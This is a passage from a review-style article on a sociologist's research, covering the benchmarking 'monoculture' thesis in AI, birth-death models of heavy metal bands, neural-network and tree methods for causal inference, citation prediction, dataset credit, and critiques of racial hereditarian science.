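Koch and Peterson wrote that researchers made essentially no major innovations in neural network design after 2017 and before 2021, and that scaling drove the field. More recent evidence suggests a much larger role for algorithms. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He can draw on training records whose contents outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* similarly estimates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to train a model to the same capability.

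This counts against any version of the thesis in which researchers merely build bigger models. It is weaker evidence against a monoculture of deep learning, because the improved models are still neural networks. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also explains that many algorithmic innovations help little in small training runs and more in large ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the design it replaced grows as models get larger. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits Koch and Peterson's point about who can afford to take part.

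However, if every new idea within deep learning counts as more of the same, almost nothing could disprove the monoculture thesis. A more informative question, which Kaplan's figures don't address, is whether researchers can still build a career on a method that is easier to explain or needs less data but doesn't top a benchmark.

### The later version

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the paper and also a preprint, covers the same years with the same kinds of evidence, but describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarking and deep learning. Benchmarks favoured accuracy, at which large-scale deep learning excelled. The opacity of deep learning also made organic evaluation harder, so researchers relied more on benchmarks.

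The 2024 version already contained parts of this idea, but the new emphasis better accounts for the 25 years of coexistence. Benchmarking no longer has to produce a monoculture by itself, because the cycle starts only once deep learning pulls ahead. However, a two-way relationship is harder to test, especially in one field. The abstract also focuses less on whether science needs basic research and more on the risk that formal evaluation will narrow other creative fields, including law and art.

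### Use and criticism of the thesis

Most recent work citing Koch and Peterson adopts their conclusion without testing it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, repeats their account of how the rival methods faded and their list of social harms. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites them in arguing that researchers should value new ideas above small leaderboard gains.

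*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that companies highlight when they release models, and concludes that these serve less as standard measurements than as flexible marketing material. Formal evaluation, as Koch and Peterson define it, needs a common standard. If companies can choose whichever tests make their models look good, AI may have lost some of the discipline that DARPA's contests imposed, even though it still reports numerical scores.

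Koch and Peterson also predicted that the monoculture would spread to other sciences, and *From inference to prediction* (2026) partly supports this. Since 2015, publications using deep learning and AI have grown faster than total output in all four of the broad scientific domains it covers, while those using linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, have stagnated or grown more slowly than total output. This shows that the use of deep learning and AI has spread, but not that benchmarks or dependence on technology companies have spread too.

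Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, use the term differently, to describe scientists who come to work in similar ways because they rely on the same AI tools. In their simulation, each research strategy is a set of yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision can depend on others. AI tools that gave everyone the same advice helped only when scientists used them moderately and the problem divided neatly into parts. Advice tailored to each team's situation helped across a wider range of problems.

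## Statistical models and other studies: culture, causes and race research

Koch and Peterson used LiteRate to estimate how quickly papers on rival AI methods appeared, but it can track any population whose members come and go. In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Cultural Change*, Koch, Silvestro and Foster studied the history of heavy metal using diversification rates, the kind of estimate LiteRate produces.

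### Metal bands as a population

Explanations of cultural change tend to focus either on individuals or on the public culture they share. Koch, Silvestro and Foster try to join the two by following the ideas and objects themselves. Their model treats a band's formation as a birth and its break-up as a death, and the same approach could be applied to laws, hashtags or technologies. Anything that changes the number of bands must do so through the birth rate or the death rate.

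Biologists use similar models to estimate from fossils how often species appeared and died out. Suppose 500 bands are active at the start of a year, 50 new ones form and 10 break up. The birth rate is 50/500, or 0.10 per band, and the death rate is 10/500, or 0.02, so the population grows by 8% to 540. If 54 bands form the next year, the number of new bands has risen but the birth rate is still 0.10. If only 27 form, the birth rate has halved to 0.05.

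A drop like that could be chance, so the software has to weigh how likely a real shift is. In the simplest version of the model, the probability of the data in a period with constant rates is proportional to

$$\lambda^{B}\mu^{D}e^{-(\lambda+\mu)S}$$

where $\lambda$ is the birth rate, $\mu$ is the death rate, $B$ and $D$ are the numbers of births and deaths, and $S$ is the number of years that all the bands were active, added together. In the example, two birth rates make the observed births about 84 times more probable than the best single rate does. But extra shifts never make the best fit worse, so a program that looked only at fit would find a shift every year. LiteRate instead samples many possible histories by adding, moving and removing shifts, and it returns most often to the histories that are most probable given the data and its starting assumptions. A shift that turns up in nearly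 all of them is well supported.

Finding a shift doesn't explain it. Biologists often suspect competition when species appear more slowly as a habitat fills up. For metal, the scarce resource would be the time and attention that people can spend learning about the music and playing it. A common way to write this in biology is

$$\lambda = \lambda_0\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

where $N$ is the current population, $K$ is the size at which births stop, and $\lambda_0$ is the birth rate when there is no crowding. If $\lambda_0$ is 0.20 and $K$ is 1,000, the birth rate is 0.10 with 500 bands and 0.05 with 750. If the economy mattered more, the rate should follow something like incomes or unemployment, however many bands there were.

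The preprint covers every metal band active between 1968 and 2000 and reports strong evidence that competition between ideas shaped the genre. The project has since grown to more than 30,000 bands over fifty years, according to the University of Chicago. The university's summary of Koch's research says that competition, rather than economic or historical trends, was the main reason subgenres emerged and became popular.

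Testing competition against economic trends is more convincing than fitting a curve to the number of bands, but much else changed as metal aged. Record companies may have lost interest, or teenagers may have taken up hip hop. Hip hop also competes for attention, but the number of metal bands wouldn't measure that. The counts also give a band that recorded one demo the same weight as Metallica. Comparing subgenres offers a sharper test, because if crowding matters, the number of new thrash metal bands should depend more on the number of existing thrash bands than on the number of existing doom metal bands.

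### Finding who responds to a treatment

Koch's work on cause and effect uses the potential outcomes framework. Each person has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with a treatment and $Y(0)$ without it, and the effect of the treatment is the difference. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so researchers estimate averages. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average for people who share certain characteristics $x$:

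$$\text{CATE}(x) = E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x]$$

Suppose premature infants from poor families would average 95 on a cognitive test with special childcare and 87 without it. The CATE for those families is 8 points, even if the average effect across all families is only 4.

Sociologists studying how an effect varies usually choose which groups to compare, often by race or gender. Koch's article in *Sociological Methodology*, *Uncovering Sociological Effect Heterogeneity Using Tree-Based Machine Learning* (Brand, Xu and colleagues, 2021), argues that this can miss the groups whose responses differ most. If researchers instead try dozens of groups and report the striking ones, some differences will look significant by chance.

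Brand and colleagues used causal trees, a method that Susan Athey and Guido Imbens developed. A causal tree splits the sample in two at whichever characteristic and cut-off best separates people with different treatment effects, then splits each part again. To avoid mistaking chance differences for real ones, the researchers choose the groups with one part of the data and estimate the effects with another.

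They used the method to study whether finishing college protects people from low-wage work. According to slides at the National Academies, the data came from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, the treatment was completing college by age 25, and the outcome was low-wage work between ages 25 and 50. The usual subgroups missed some of the most responsive people the tree identified.

People who finish college differ from those who don't in many other ways, so the authors adjusted for measured differences by three methods, including matching graduates with similar non-graduates. They also checked how much an unmeasured difference could change the results within each group. A single tree is limited because it makes the best split at each step without looking ahead. The authors recommend trees for finding groups but acknowledge that forests, which average many trees, have replaced single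 trees for estimating effects.

### Neural networks for causal inference

According to Koch, *Sociological Methods and Research* published "A Primer on Deep Learning for Causal Inference" in 2024. "Deep Learning of Potential Outcomes", an earlier preprint (Koch, Sainburg and colleagues, 2021), introduces social scientists to methods that machine learning researchers had already developed. It comes with tutorials that assume no experience programming neural networks.

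One of the simpler methods is TARNet, which Shalit and colleagues proposed in 2017. For the childcare example, it would work as follows:

1. The network takes in each child's measured characteristics, $X$, such as family income.
2. Shared layers turn these into a new set of numbers, $\Phi(X)$, called a representation.
3. The network then divides into two branches. One predicts the child's test score with childcare and the other predicts it without.
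4. During training, only the branch that matches what happened to the child can learn from the error, because the other outcome is unknown. Both branches send corrections back to the shared layers.
5. After training, researchers run every child through both branches and subtract. Predictions of 96 and 90 give an estimated effect of 6 points.

The shared layers are there to find characteristics that help to predict both outcomes. A later version, CFRNet, also pushes the treated and untreated groups to look alike in the representation. It does this by minimising

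$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Y_i-h(\Phi(X_i),T_i)\bigr)^2+\lambda\,d(\Phi_1,\Phi_0)+\alpha R(h)$$

Here $h$ is the prediction from the branch for the treatment the child actually received, $T_i$. The second term measures the distance between the representations of the treated and untreated groups, and the third discourages needless complexity. The researcher sets $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, which is unrelated to birth rates here.

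No amount of network design removes the assumptions behind the estimate. Koch and colleagues list four:

- **Ignorability:** the researchers have measured everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome. If more anxious parents seek out childcare and also read to their children more, and nobody measured anxiety, the estimate will be wrong.
- **Consistency:** the treatment is the same for everyone, and one child's treatment doesn't affect another child's score.
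- **Overlap:** every kind of family has some chance of getting childcare and some chance of not getting it.
- **Invertibility:** the original characteristics could in principle be recovered from the representation, so that the network hasn't thrown away something that needed adjusting for.

The last assumption conflicts with the aim of making the two groups look alike, because an easy way to do that is to discard the differences between them. The researcher may need to control for those differences. The preprint also mentions a criticism that the groups can overlap heavily in the representation and still be biased in unknown ways.

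Koch and colleagues see the greatest promise in data that ordinary regression handles badly, such as photographs. For example, a study might ask whether politicians who look competent win more elections. Age could confound the result, because older politicians may look more competent and are also more likely to be incumbents. A neural network could adjust for signs of age in the photographs even if nobody had recorded the politicians' ages. Researchers would then not need to measure every confounder directly, as long as the unmeasured ones leave some trace in the data.

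The preprint reports that neural networks appear to estimate varying effects with substantially less bias than other machine learning methods. Such claims are hard to check on real data because nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the treatment, so researchers rely heavily on simulations in which they set the true effects. *Comparing Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials* (2025) tested 18 methods on simulations based on two large education experiments. A method that combines many small decision trees did best on average, but no method predicted individual effects with high accuracy. Effects are easier to estimate in randomised trials than in other studies, because chance decides who gets the treatment.

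### Predicting a new paper's citations

Koch also helped to design a neural network that predicts how many citations a paper will receive, a subject close to that of his first NSF fellowship. Earlier methods often needed several years of citations to predict the rest. That is too late for many papers, since half of cited papers in computer science and physics receive most of their citations within five years. *HINTS* (Jiang, Koch and Sun, 2021) aims to predict yearly counts from the moment of publication.

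Their system starts with a network for each past year that links papers to their authors, keywords, venues and references. A graph neural network, which learns from the links between items, gives each item a list of numbers that reflects its position that year. The system keeps an item's numbers similar from one year to the next so it can follow a trend, such as a young researcher becoming better known.

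A new paper has no history, so the system invents one by taking a weighted average of the histories of its authors, venue, keywords and references. From this it estimates three quantities for a standard citation curve: the paper's "fitness" $\eta$, the timing of its peak $\mu$, and a spread $\sigma$ that governs how slowly interest fades. The predicted total after $l$ years is

$$C_l=\alpha\left[\exp\left(\eta\,F\!\left(\frac{\ln l-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right)-1\right]$$

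where $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant for all papers. With $\alpha$ at 30, a paper with a fitness of 1 would eventually collect about 52 citations and one with a fitness of 2 about 192. The curve comes from work led by Dashun Wang, whose group Koch later joined at Northwestern.

The authors trained the system on older papers and tested it on later ones, from 2010 to 2015 in computer science and from 2005 to 2010 in physics. They compared it with a decision-tree method that used hand-picked features, a neural network called DeepCas that predicts what will become popular, and two reduced versions of their system. The table gives the average error over five years on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better.

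| Method | Computer science | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees with hand-picked features | 1.085 | 0.995 |
| DeepCas | 1.037 | 0.955 |
| HINTS, treating all links alike | 0.925 | 0.932 |
| HINTS without the citation curve | 1.011 | 1.023 |
| Full HINTS | 0.854 | 0.914 |

The full system's error was 17.6% lower than DeepCas's in computer science but only 4.3% lower in physics. If the logarithms are natural, an error of 0.854 means that a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about 2.3. The decision trees did better in the first year in computer science, which the authors attribute to overfitting the many uncited papers. Removing the citation curve made predictions worse in both fields, so building in what researchers already knew about citations helped.

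Jiang and colleagues suggest that scientists and funders could use the system to find "hidden gems", because it predicted the average path of highly cited papers well. However, they grouped those papers by the citations they eventually received. A funder would need to know how many of the papers with high predictions went on to succeed, and Jiang and colleagues found that some papers with very similar authors, venues and topics had very different fates. The system also takes no account of a paper's argument. Funders who relied on it would mostly reward known authors, prestigious venues and fashionable topics, and would probably miss excellent papers by unknown researchers.

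*Modeling Dynamic Heterogeneous Graph and Node Importance for Future Citation Prediction* (2023) describes a later system with a similar three-part design and the same kind of curve, but with a newer graph network and a separate measure of each item's importance.

### Credit for work on data

Citations can also miss important work. Oala, Maskey and colleagues (2023), in *DMLR*, give the example of MNIST, a well-known dataset of handwritten digits. The government researchers who collected the original handwriting in the early 1990s had fewer than 150 citations for their publications by October 2023. Many people instead cite the dataset using a paper that introduced a neural network, and that paper had 60,000.

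Koch is one of 38 authors of this article, so it is a poor guide to his individual views. It grew out of a July 2023 workshop in Honolulu and appeared in the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* in May 2024. The authors want researchers to maintain public datasets as programmers maintain software, with shared formats and regular updates. They also warn that companies increasingly keep the data behind leading models private, whereas open datasets drove most advances in the 2010s. Koch's earlier count of dataset use relied on public records, and a similar count could not cover data that companies never disclose.

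The University of Chicago also lists *Science* among the journals that have published Koch's work, but doesn't name the article.

### Research on race and heredity

Koch, Aaron Panofsky and Kushan Dasgupta have studied racial hereditarian research, which attributes average differences between racial groups, such as those in intelligence test scores, to genes. Its defenders often appeal to the neutrality of science. Critics regard it as scientific racism, and those within psychology point to the extremists who use it. Koch also treats it as a case of scientific evaluation, because the papers passed peer review at some journal.

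Far-right groups draw on mainstream genetics as well. *Typological thinking in human genomics research contributes to the production and prominence of scientific racism* describes an earlier study of white supremacists, on which Koch did not work. The white supremacists circulate ready-made images known as "red pills", many of them charts from genetics papers with the context removed or the labels changed. Some of these charts come from STRUCTURE, a program that divides people's ancestry among a number of clusters. The researcher chooses that number, so a chart with five colours doesn't show that humanity has five natural races, though it can easily seem to in an online argument.

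In *Confronting the "Weaponization" of Genetics by Racists Online and Elsewhere* (2024), Panofsky, Dasgupta, Nicole Iturriaga and Koch argue that geneticists share responsibility for making their work so easy to exploit. They note that mass shooters and political insiders have cited genomics to justify violence and coercive policies against racial minorities. They recommend that geneticists change routine practices that feed eugenic thinking, answer misuse where it spreads instead of only in journals, and reform the professional norms that let it flourish. The article appeared in a special report of the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal. The Hastings Center's *Expanding the Agenda for a More Just Genomics* summarises the first recommendation as reforming practices that make race appear to be genetic.

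It is unclear how much such reforms would achieve. People who already crop and relabel charts can do the same to more careful ones, but a chart that never sorts people into continental groups takes more effort to misuse. The change may also make the science more accurate. Comparing how often extremists share charts drawn in different ways would help answer the question, since evidence that they use genetics can't settle it.

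*Genetics and Scientific Values* (2025), by te Nijenhuis, Pesta and Fuerst, also replied to the article in the same journal. All three have themselves published on group differences in intelligence.

Koch is now developing classifiers based on large language models to identify ethically problematic papers on race and heredity, according to the University of Chicago. Much of the criticism of the field has focused on authors linked to *Mankind Quarterly*, a journal long associated with scientific racism. A classifier that can screen tens of thousands of abstracts could show whether the problem is mostly confined to that circle or extends to researchers with ordinary careers, who would not be affected by retractions and boycotts of one journal. Its results would depend on whose ethical judgements it was trained on, and it could confuse abstracts that criticise hereditarian claims about race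 and intelligence with abstracts that defend them.
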